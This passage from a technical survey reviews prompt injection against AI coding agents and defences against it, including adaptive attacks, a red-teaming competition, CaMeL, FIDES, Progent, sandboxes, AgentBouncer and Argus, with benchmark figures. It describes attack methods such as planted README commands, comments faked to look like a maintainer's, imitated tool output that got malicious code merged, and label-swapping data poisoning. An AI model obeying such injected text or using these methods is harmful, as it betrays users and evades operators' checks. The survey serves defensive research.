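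|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the user's request probably didn't cause it, so MELON flags a possible injection. The other four defences are detectors.

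GPT-5 Mini appeared safe without any defence under the fixed attack, but the adaptive attack worked on it in three cases out of four. PIGuard and MELON also appeared perfect on Gemini under the fixed attack. PIGuard gave Gemini the most protection against the adaptive attack, but with it the agent failed at most of its ordinary work. The Protect AI rates are not quite comparable with the others, because the researchers left out attacks that the detector had made impossible by removing the secret the attacker wanted.

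### The human red-teaming competition

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked agents for cash prizes. The automated attack and the human competitors both attempted the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The automated attack succeeded on 69%, while at least one person succeeded on every combination. These figures overstate any one person's advantage over the automated attack, because hundreds of people could attempt each combination and the automated attack had only one run. Of the three people who tried all 29, one succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the automated attack.

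Most individual submissions failed, and some defences made success rarer. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. If those rates held for every attempt, an attacker would need about nine attempts on average without MELON and 250 with it. MELON therefore helps when each attempt takes money or effort, or risks discovery. It helps less against text in a popular README, because many agents may read it and each reading gives the attacker another attempt.

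The competition's results were also noisy. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). The competitors had very different levels of skill and chose what to submit, which may explain the difference.

### An attacker who sees less

The automated attacker in these tests could read the agent's full response, which someone who plants text in a README usually can't do. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) built AutoInject, an attack program whose only feedback is whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal and, in most tests, whether it also completed the user's task. AutoInject uses a small language model and makes at most 260 attempts per case.

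In a test of Meta-SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model on 32 cases chosen from the hardest in AgentDojo, five of six standard attack templates never worked and the sixth worked once (3.12%). AutoInject succeeded in seven cases (21.88%), with a 95% interval of about 11% to 39%. This is good evidence that the fixed templates missed a weakness, but the sample is too small to show precisely how large it is.

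Nasr and colleagues' rate of 96% on the same model does not contradict this, because their attack program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, had about three times as many attempts and could read the agent's replies. When Xin Chen and colleagues rebuilt that program with the same small model, budget and information as AutoInject, it succeeded in 13.9% of banking cases against GPT-5-nano, compared with 36.6% for AutoInject. How strong a defence appears therefore depends on the resources of the attacker who tests it.

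An attacker who gets no feedback from the target could tune an attack on another model and hope it also works on the target. Xin Chen and colleagues tried this with attacks tuned on GPT-5-nano. For one attacker goal in the banking tasks, the attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On eight cases from all four AgentDojo settings, the rates were 48.3% and 55.8%, respectively. These results are too uneven for an attacker to rely on, but someone targeting users of a public coding agent could install the same product and practise on it.

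Claude Haiku 4.5 did not fit the test because it kept asking for clarification before acting. Xin Chen and colleagues suggest that training models to ask before sensitive actions may be an effective defence. Asking would help only if someone was available to answer and could recognise a bad command.

### SkillShield, a defence for coding agents

*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for agents that run commands. Before the agent is deployed, a language model analyses known attacks, or records of an agent failing to refuse them, and writes up to 10,000 characters of security rules. The operator puts these rules in the system prompt, where they stay for the whole session. The method suits companies that use a model through a provider and can't retrain it.

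The researchers tested six models on RedCode, a set of harmful requests for coding agents. A general set of rules based on known attacks reduced the rate of harmful execution from 67.4% to 43.6%. The average severity of the malware that the agents wrote, on a scale of 0 to 10, fell from 3.37 to 0.58. Llama Guard 3, a detector, reduced harmful execution about as much, to 42.7%, but using it requires running a second model.

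Wu and colleagues got better results by writing separate rules for each type of attack, which reduced harmful execution to 14.5%. But an operator would have to know in advance which type to expect, and a general-purpose coding agent could face any of them.

To measure how often the protected models refused harmless requests, the researchers showed them 731 ordinary programming tasks. With the general rules, the models refused an average of 0.14% of the tasks on safety grounds. Some rules based on past failures caused far more refusals, and in one configuration a model refused 16.3%. The researchers did not check whether the agents could still finish the tasks.

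That omission matters because refusals explain only part of SkillShield's success. With general rules based on past failures, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused 0.1% of the harmful requests, but only 7.4% of the attacks succeeded. In nearly all the other cases, the agent attempted the harmful task and failed. If the rules also make the agent fail at ordinary work, the refusal rate would not reflect it.

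RedCode's requests were also harmful in themselves, and the test did not distinguish a user's instructions from instructions planted in a file. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well SkillShield handles injected commands that look like routine work. Wu and colleagues did not test attacks tuned to SkillShield's rules. They did test two existing ways of disguising requests, and one of them, wrapping the request in a fictional role or scenario, raised the attack success rate against some versions of the rules.

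PromptGuard refused 99.6% of requests that used the same disguise but hardly any of the plain ones, which suggests that it was reacting to the disguise rather than to the harm.

### Whether training can solve the problem

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that developers will ever fully remove prompt injection. In his view, language models lack a distinction between instructions and data, which detection, training and data marking all try to add. He still recommends techniques that make attacks harder, but warns against any product that claims to stop attacks. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

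Evidence suggests that training helps models resist prompt injection. Guo and colleagues report fewer failures with almost no loss of ability, and Meta-SecAlign's training roughly halved the success rate of a strong attack. The trained model runs no more slowly than before. Training also works against attackers who copy a known phrase into many public files, and such attackers may be common.

The adaptive tests favour David C's view of current systems, because they broke defences of every kind they covered, including training. They don't prove that a better defence is impossible, and neither does his argument about how models work, because a model without a built-in boundary might still learn to respect one very reliably.

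An important question is whether training against adaptive attacks would protect a model from attacks that were not in its training. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only training that kept generating new attacks produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it used. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini in a similar way, and it then reached the top score on an internal test of injection against agents, but that test used fixed attacks. GPT-5 Mini had already resisted every fixed attack in Nasr and colleagues' experiment before the adaptive attack broke it, so a perfect score against fixed attacks is weak evidence that the training protects against adaptive ones.

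A team that runs coding agents has to decide how much to rely on the model's resistance. A failure rate of 1% may be acceptable for an agent that drafts summaries but far too high for one that holds a credential to the model registry. As well as limits on what an injection can do, David C suggests logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early ones may leave traces.

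Nasr and colleagues excluded from their automated tests defences in which the agent chooses its actions before it reads any outside text. Planted text could not have changed the agent's plan in most of the test cases. The researchers note that such designs suit fewer tasks. In the case of the failing training job, for example, the agent could not have planned the repair before reading the log.

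## Formal models and agent designs that limit injected text

Fixing the plan first is one of several ways to protect an agent without relying on a model to recognise an attack. These designs assume that injected text will sometimes fool a model, and they use ordinary software to limit what a fooled model can do. Some come with mathematical guarantees, which cover specific properties under specific assumptions.

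### Prompt injection in symbols

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, defined prompt injection in terms of two tasks. The user wants the *target task*, which consists of an instruction s and some data x. The application joins the two and sends them to a model f, which returns f(s ⊕ x), where ⊕ means joining pieces of text. The attacker wants an *injected task*, with its own instruction s′ and data x′. An attack is a method A for producing altered data:

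x̃ = A(x, s′, x′)

The attack succeeds if the application, now using f(s ⊕ x̃), completes the injected task instead of the target task. In the researchers' example, an application uses the model to check whether a job applicant has enough experience with a programming library, and the applicant adds text to the CV that makes the model answer yes.

The attacker controls x̃ but not s. A defender can change f through training or inspect x̃ with a detector. The formula ends with the model's reply, but an agent's software then acts on that reply, so the defender can also intervene at that step.

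The definition doesn't quite fit the failing training job. Under the definition, the injected task replaces the target task, but the README's attacker would prefer the agent to run the extra command and also finish the repair, so that nobody becomes suspicious.

### Labels for trusted and untrusted data

In information-flow control, which dates back to at least the 1970s, software attaches labels to data, updates them as the data moves, and checks them before important actions. An *integrity* label records how much the data can be trusted, and a *confidentiality* label records who may read it.

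When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. *APPA* (2026), a design for labelling data in agents, writes the rule like this:

(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

R is the set of permitted readers and t is the level of trust. If the engineering and support teams may read one file and only engineering may read another, only engineering may read a summary of both. If either file is untrusted, so is the summary.

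The strongest property that labels could enforce is *non-interference*. For integrity, it means that untrusted data has no effect on what the agent does:

actions(T, U₁) = actions(T, U₂), for any U₁ and U₂

T is all the trusted data, and U₁ and U₂ are two versions of the untrusted data. With this property, neither an attacker nor an honest maintainer could change which tools the agent calls by rewriting the README.

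*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task *data independent* if the same sequence of tool calls would complete it whatever the data contained. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data independent, but repairing the training job isn't, because the right edit depends on what went wrong. An agent that fully satisfied non-interference could do only data-independent tasks.

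Labels are also hard to track through a language model, which may use any part of its input in any part of its reply. The cautious approach is to treat everything the model writes as untrusted once it has read anything untrusted. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies this rule, called a "low watermark", to helper agents. Once a helper has read outside data, the software blocks its calls to any tool that requires more trustworthy input.

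### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed an assistant with two models. A *privileged* model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a *quarantined* model reads that text but has no tools.

CaMeL's designers found a weakness in this arrangement, and Willison (2025) accepted their point in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, text in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then follow its plan correctly but send the document to the attacker.

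CaMeL therefore adds labels. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, and Willison describe the process, which has five main steps.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program for it in a restricted form of Python. It has seen no outside content at this point.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the tools and stores their results in variables whose contents the privileged model never sees.
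3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value of a specified kind, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. A value derived from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call.

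Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program. It might still change which address the model extracts, but the label shows that the address came from an email, and the policy allows reminders only to trusted recipients. The system can ask the user before sending one to anyone else.

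*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. *Control-flow integrity* means that the attacker can't change which calls the program contains, their order or the conditions for making them. *Data-flow security* means that the attacker can't corrupt the values that go into those calls or that determine whether those conditions are met. Separating the two models provides control-flow integrity, but data-flow security depends on the labels and policies.

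CaMeL's designers say, in a passage Willison quotes, that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. They also say that prompt injection is not fully solved, partly because users have to write and maintain the policies.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, later tested CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on a modified AgentDojo. They used a strict setting in which actions in a branch of the program also count as untrusted if an untrusted value decides whether that branch runs. In this setting, the agent completed 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without CaMeL.

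Injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time with no defence and at most 0.7% of the time with any defence in the study, so these results provide little evidence about CaMeL's security. A set of 108 attacks that planted false data was a better test. None of them worked against the strict setting, while 49.1% worked on the unprotected agent.

### FIDES and the price of a yes-or-no answer

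FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model work one step at a time. The model receives trusted results directly. When a tool returns a result less trusted than the conversation so far, the software stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.

The model can send an isolated second model a question about the hidden text and limit the form of the answer. For example, the question might be whether an email requests a meeting, with only yes or no allowed. The answer carries one bit of information, too little to contain a command. A policy can therefore let the agent act on the answer even though it came from untrusted text.

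The attacker may still choose that bit. If the agent asks 20 yes-or-no questions about a hostile document, the attacker can choose among 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of answers. Each combination leads only to actions that the planning model selected, but some of those actions could suit the attacker.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The unprotected agent carried out 152 attacks, by their corrected count. Hiding untrusted data reduced this to 21, and checking labels before each tool call reduced it to zero. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed without an attack.

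| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 42% for a basic agent with the same checks and 84% for an agent with none. Some failures occurred because GPT-4o mishandled variables, and using o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent.

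The perfect security score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers labeled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company can't choose labels this way, since it doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. The researchers also switched off the yes-or-no restriction in these tests because few of the tasks needed it.

Costa and colleagues proved *explicit secrecy*, which stops secret data from flowing directly to a place where an outsider can see it. An outsider might still infer something about the data from which tools the agent calls, and in what order. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for describing agents, has a stronger guarantee that covers these indirect flows. According to the paper, such leaks can be efficient in systems where data and control are interchangeable.

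Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, found a similar tradeoff with a design that checks a complete plan before running any of it. Label checks reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero. They also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate plans passed outside data to an action that required trusted data.

### Rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a list of rules, such as one that permits Slack messages only to Alice, and blocks any call that no rule allows. It doesn't track where data came from. A language model writes the first list from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

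Injected text might influence those proposals, so a *solver*, a program that decides logical questions, compares the new list with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that list P allows, the new list P′ takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new list cannot allow anything the old one didn't unless a person or a rule set by the operator approves the expansion. In AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the changes were expansions.

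Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary work, even though the researchers had it approve every expansion of the agent's permissions automatically to imitate a careless user. This is a much better tradeoff between security and usefulness than the label-based systems offer, but Progent's guarantee is weaker. It can't stop attacks that use only permitted calls, which Shi and colleagues exclude from its scope. For example, an agent repairing a training job may need permission to edit scripts and install packages, and an attack might require only those permissions.

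### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard reliably, so they describe six patterns for agents with narrower tasks.

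| Pattern | What it enforces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't react to what it finds |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | It can't add a step, and outside data can still alter the contents of a call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Details that don't fit the answer are lost |
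| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | That model can't reason about the text |
| Code-then-execute | The agent writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | The program has to anticipate every case |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The reply can't use details from the prompt |

CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern, with labels added. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a version of the dual-LLM pattern safest for a coding agent. In this version, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted description of the available functions, perhaps with names limited to 30 characters. The conversion would probably remove an injected command, but it would also remove the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

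Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that a team can apply without building anything. Within one session, an agent working unsupervised should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The agent in the failing training job has all three. In Meta's example, an internal coding agent gives up the first because everything it reads is filtered by author. That filter would remove the outside group's README, including its correct explanation of the new format.

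Taking the registry credential away from the agent would not remove the second property, because the nightly job would still run the agent's edited script with that credential. A team that overlooked this would appear to satisfy the rule without doing so. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to limiting permissions and warns that people may approve actions blindly.

### Labels in the failing training job

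Suppose the company adopts a strict rule that no command or edit may depend on untrusted data. The engineer's request is trusted, but the README is not, because outsiders write it. The table shows what would happen during the repair.

| Action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the log and the README | Allowed | Reading changes nothing |
| Run the attacker's command | Refused | The command came from the README |
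| Install a package that the new format really requires | Refused | The package's name came from the README |
| Change the script to match the new format | Refused | The edit depends on the README |
| Tell the engineer about the new format | Allowed | The engineer decides what to do next |

The rule stops the attack and the repair for the same reason. The agent can still diagnose the problem, which is useful, but the engineer has to make the change.

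A looser policy could let a few restricted facts through. Suppose the column that changed gives each message's priority, which used to be a word and is now a number from 1 to 3. The correct edit to the script depends on whether 1 means high or low. The quarantined model could read the README and return only one of those two answers, so it could not pass on the attacker's command. The policy could then permit an edit based on that answer.

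Limiting the answer to one bit prevented arbitrary command execution but not data poisoning. If the attacker changed the README to give the wrong answer, the script would swap high and low priority throughout the outside dataset. If 20% of its messages were high priority and 20% were low, 40% of the labels would be wrong. The job would still finish normally and upload the model. A test on the company's own messages should reveal the problem, but a test set taken from the same outside data would have the same swapped labels.

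Writing a plan with many branches doesn't remove this weakness. Foerster and colleagues tried such plans for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner has to prepare for whatever might appear. Their average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add new actions, but they could steer the agent into an existing branch, for example with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Similarly, a repair plan might include a branch that drops a column if the dataset no longer supports it, and a false README could make the agent take that branch.

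*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) acknowledges that agents may legitimately need to follow outside documentation, and suggests that a verified signature could justify giving that documentation a less restrictive label. But a signature shows only who wrote the README, so it would not have helped in the jqwik case.

The engineer could also approve individual edits. This would restore most of the agent's usefulness, but the engineer would need to check each claim against something other than the README.

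### False data without a new instruction

In an attack that Choi and colleagues call *agent data injection*, the model treats the attacker's text as trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author or the result of an earlier tool call. The agent continues with the user's task but uses false information. This differs from ordinary prompt injection, in which the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction.

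They express the difference with an instruction I, trusted data D, untrusted data U and the attacker's text a. The symbol ≈ means that the model responds in almost the same way to both inputs:

Instruction injection: f(I, D, U + a) ≈ f(I + a, D, U)

Data injection: f(I, D, U + a) ≈ f(I, D + a, U)

The attack works because tools return records as text, with punctuation or tags to separate the fields. A conventional program recognises only the exact separators, but a language model may accept a rough imitation. Six models tested on data in JSON, a common format for structured records, returned the attacker's false value in 31% to 43% of cases. Escaping, the usual way to mark punctuation as ordinary text, didn't prevent this.

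In one demonstration, a developer asked a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended on GitHub. The attacker had posted a comment that the agent misread as two, the second apparently from the maintainer, and the agent ran the attacker's command. In another demonstration, the description of a pull request imitated the output of the tool that fetches code changes. The agent mistook this for a record that it had already reviewed some harmless code, and it merged the real, malicious change.

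Both attacks worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three asked the user for approval first, but the explanation they showed repeated the model's mistake, so the action looked reasonable.

Most defences against injected instructions did poorly here. For example, the detector Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108 false-data attacks in the AgentDojo test. The table compares some other approaches.

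| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict | 0% | 36.5% |

Random codes make it hard for an attacker to imitate a particular field. The attacks that still succeeded mostly added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment that the agent included in a total. Without policies, CaMeL still allowed 25.0% of the attacks because these attacks fooled the quarantined model into returning false values. This supports Foerster and colleagues' point that isolating the planner protects the choice of actions but not the data.

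In the failing training job, the script printed a record from the outside dataset in the log, and that record could imitate one of the company's own entries. The agent might then believe that a check had passed when it had never run. Labels can prevent this because the software assigns them by where text came from, not how it looks. But the software would need to label the record separately from the rest of the log. Labeling the whole log as trusted because the company's script wrote it would make the false entry trusted too, while labeling it all as untrusted would stop the agent from acting on the genuine error message.

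### When the labels or policies are wrong

Choi and colleagues found an example of wrong labels in CaMeL. Its normal setting allowed 23.1% of the false-data attacks, almost as many as with no policies. The cause was a bug in the interpreter rather than a flaw in the design. When the quarantined model extracted a value, the interpreter lost the label that marked it as untrusted.

Agents also often connect to tools that nobody has labelled, and treating their output as trusted would defeat the purpose of labelling. *APPA* tracks which unlabelled sources have influenced each result and allows an action only if it would still be permitted once those sources had labels. This avoids assuming that unlabelled sources are safe, but it may block much of the work of an agent with many unlabelled tools.

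Labels must also survive between sessions. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an agent saves an invoice containing an attacker's bank account number on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay. If the saved number has lost its untrusted label, the payment looks legitimate. SPA stores the label with the value and shows the planning model only a description of the saved value. In tests that spanned several requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

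A policy may be unable to express what the company wants. CaMeL checks each call as it happens, which makes it hard to state rules about a whole task. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the entire program before it runs. For a training pipeline, such a rule might be:

A[¬upload U evaluated]

The rule requires an evaluation to take place before any upload, on every possible path through the program. CaMeLoT would reject a plan that broke this rule and have the planning model write another. It simplifies loops to check them, so it sometimes rejects safe plans too. The rule would not ensure that the scoring code had not been tampered with.

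## Isolation, permissions and integrity checks

A team can also prepare as if the attacker's command will run. Sandboxes and narrow permissions limit what the command can reach. Integrity checks on data, code and models help the team notice tampering before a damaged model reaches users.

### How sandboxes confine code

A program must make a *system call* to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or send data. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel receives these calls and which calls are allowed.

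A *container* gives a program its own view of the computer's files, processes and network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which describes how to run agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, warns that one flaw in that kernel is enough to let the program escape. The program can also reach any folder, network or credential that the operator has connected to the container.

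A *system-call filter* lists the calls a program may make, and the kernel blocks the rest. The standard Linux filter, seccomp, can detect that a program is trying to open a file but can't check the file's name. A filter that lets an agent open its own scripts also lets it open any other file its account can read. Filters are therefore most useful as an extra layer around another kind of sandbox.

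gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the code and the host's kernel. It handles most requests itself. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, found that gVisor's filter let it make 84 kinds of system call to the host, out of the several hundred that Linux offers.

A *virtual machine* gives the code its own kernel, and a *microVM* is a stripped-down virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that an attacker has to break out of the program that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. In E2B, a sandbox built on the Firecracker microVM, that program could make only 55 kinds of system call.

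WebAssembly is a compact format for programs that run inside a browser or another host program. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) explains that the code runs in a single block of memory and can't access any address outside it. The code can't make system calls, so it can affect the outside world only through functions that the host program supplies. An attacker could still misuse those functions or exploit a bug in the host program. WebAssembly suits small calculations but is poorly suited to training jobs, which depend on large compiled libraries and direct use of a GPU.

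Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tested for 14 kernel features that attackers have exploited in the past. Code could reach five of them in gVisor, seven in E2B, and 11 in Daytona, which uses ordinary containers. Two other microVM products exposed 11 and 12, no fewer than Daytona. They are still less risky than a container, because code in a microVM mostly reaches these features in its own kernel. An attacker who exploited one would still be inside the virtual machine.

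Sandboxes have had flaws too, and users don't always get the fixes quickly. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked in May 2026, E2B had not updated the default copy of Firecracker in its self-hosted version for 399 days.

Even a perfect sandbox protects only what is outside it. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* examined the container in which ChatGPT ran code for data analysis. The host was safe, but injected text could start a background program in the container that added malicious links to the documents a user uploaded.

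### Why training work is hard to confine

An agent that repairs a training job needs the training data and the script inside its sandbox. The work also tends to need four things that weaken the sandbox.

Programs control a GPU through a driver that runs in the kernel, so code in a container with GPU access has another route into the host's kernel. A virtual machine can run its own driver, but it usually needs a whole GPU to itself unless the hardware can be divided. That is expensive if the agent spends most of its time on work that doesn't use the GPU, such as reading logs.

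Training data is often too large to copy into a new sandbox for each task, so teams connect shared storage instead. If the agent can write to that storage, its changes outlast the sandbox and may reach other jobs. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* recommends connecting as little storage as possible and never letting an agent write to a location that another program will later run files from. Giving an agent write access to a shared folder would break this rule if a nightly job loads its training script from that folder.

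Training code needs packages, which can run code during installation. NVIDIA advises allowing installation only from repositories that the organisation has vetted. A job that runs for days may also need credentials that stay valid that long, and engineers often leave these where any program on the machine can read them.

*Sandlock* (2026) notes that setting up a container or microVM can take disproportionately long for a Python command that runs in 50 milliseconds. This delay matters less for a training job that takes hours. The paper also notes that gVisor can cause trouble for some build tools.

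### AgentBouncer

A fixed sandbox has to allow whatever any task might need. Two systems published in November 2026 instead check an agent's system calls against its current task. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes the first.

1. When a tool tries to use a file, start a program, manage a process or connect to a network, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies AgentBouncer, which runs as a separate program.
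2. AgentBouncer checks its earlier decisions and a list of 60 kinds of request that are generally safe, such as reading system libraries.
3. If these don't settle the matter, a language model reads the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's explanation for it. It decides whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. The less necessary a request seems, the surer the model must be that it is safe.
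4. The kernel then carries out the call or returns a permission error, and the agent continues.

A similar check covers web requests. It shows the model the full address and contents, because a system call shows only a numerical destination.

The researchers combined 85 attack goals with four delivery methods to make 340 attacks. They paired each with a task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub. The agent and AgentBouncer both used GPT-5.6 Luna. The table compares AgentBouncer with Drift, which checks tool calls against a plan, and AgentSentinel, which monitors what programs do and stops them after a harmful action.

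| How the attack arrived | No defence | Drift | AgentSentinel | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command added to the task description | 97.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% | 12.9% |
| Tool with a hidden harmful action | 100% | 100% | 50.6% | 7.1% |
| Malicious script already on the machine | 100% | 100% | 25.9% | 15.3% |
| Malicious code in the project's tests | 100% | 100% | 42.4% | 7.1% |

Overall, AgentBouncer reduced the attack success rate from 99.4% to 10.6%. Drift failed completely when the harm was hidden inside a tool or script, because the tool call looked normal. AgentSentinel could detect the harm, but in 24 attacks it stopped the program after the damage was complete.

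When there was no attack, the agent completed 72.9% of tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.5% without it, so the defence did not visibly reduce task completion. It added an average of 47 seconds (79%) and $0.0036 (38%) to each task. This overhead is low because the language model made only about eight of the 28,167 decisions in a typical task. The rest came from the list and from earlier decisions.

The researchers also tried the list alone, refusing everything it didn't cover. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.2% of tasks because it couldn't change the project's files. Strict labels had the same problem in the failing training job, where they blocked both the attack and the repair.

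Most of the 36 successful attacks did something that wasn't clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. A more worrying group of 20 attacks tried to add malicious code to a file that runs whenever a shell starts. Five worked, because AgentBouncer's model could identify the file a program was trying to change but not what the program would write to it.

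The same gap matters in the failing training job. The agent has to edit the training script, so an injected command that adds a line to corrupt the labels would make the same kind of request as the genuine repair. Joos and Pradel acknowledge that code may not look unsafe if it causes harm in a later automated job.

The attacks were also fixed, and nobody tuned them to fool AgentBouncer's model. That model never sees tool output, but it does read a misled agent's explanation. Attacks that altered the task description, which the model also reads, succeeded about twice as often as the others. An adaptive attack might succeed considerably more often than 10.6% of the time.

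### Argus and rules in the kernel

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the second system, Argus. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small, checked programs into the kernel. Argus can attach to an existing agent without changes to the agent's code.

Argus bases its rules on the user's request. A language model that sees only this request lists the files and sites the user named and what the user wants done with each. If the user asks for a summary of a report, the agent may read the report but not delete it. The agent may also read and change files in its working folder and contact sites the company has approved, such as a package repository. Text in a README can't add to these permissions.

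The kernel holds certain actions, including sending data out and changing files elsewhere on the machine, until Argus approves them. If the rules don't cover an action, another language model checks whether it fits the request and can allow it only with at least 70% confidence. Otherwise, Argus stops the process responsible, and the agent can try another approach. Argus also marks any process that has opened a credentials file, along with processes that receive data from it. A marked process needs further approval even to contact a site on the company's list.

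The researchers tested Argus on 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks. They ran each case five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. By their figures, Argus reduced the attack success rate by an average of 28.6 percentage points across four models, and 74.1% of attacks failed when it was running. Task completion fell by 0.7 points.

Most of the published totals leave out 15 attacks that tried to disable Argus itself, but the total for GPT-5.1 with Argus includes them. The table leaves them out of every total, which makes the average reduction 27.3 points.

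| Model | Successful attacks without Argus | Successful attacks with Argus | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 108 of 111 | 49 of 111 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 111 | 31 of 111 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 of 111 | 0 of 111 | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 63 of 111 | 41 of 111 | 27.9% |

Fifteen of the attacks tried to make the agent run a command planted in documentation, like the one in the failing training job. All 15 worked on GPT-5.1 without Argus, and none worked with it. The other three models resisted nearly all of them even without Argus, so this result comes from a single model. Argus was much weaker against attacks that leaked data through web searches, 12 of which still worked on GPT-5.1. On the same model, CaMeL stopped slightly fewer attacks than Argus and completed 77.0% of tasks, compared with 98.2% for Argus.

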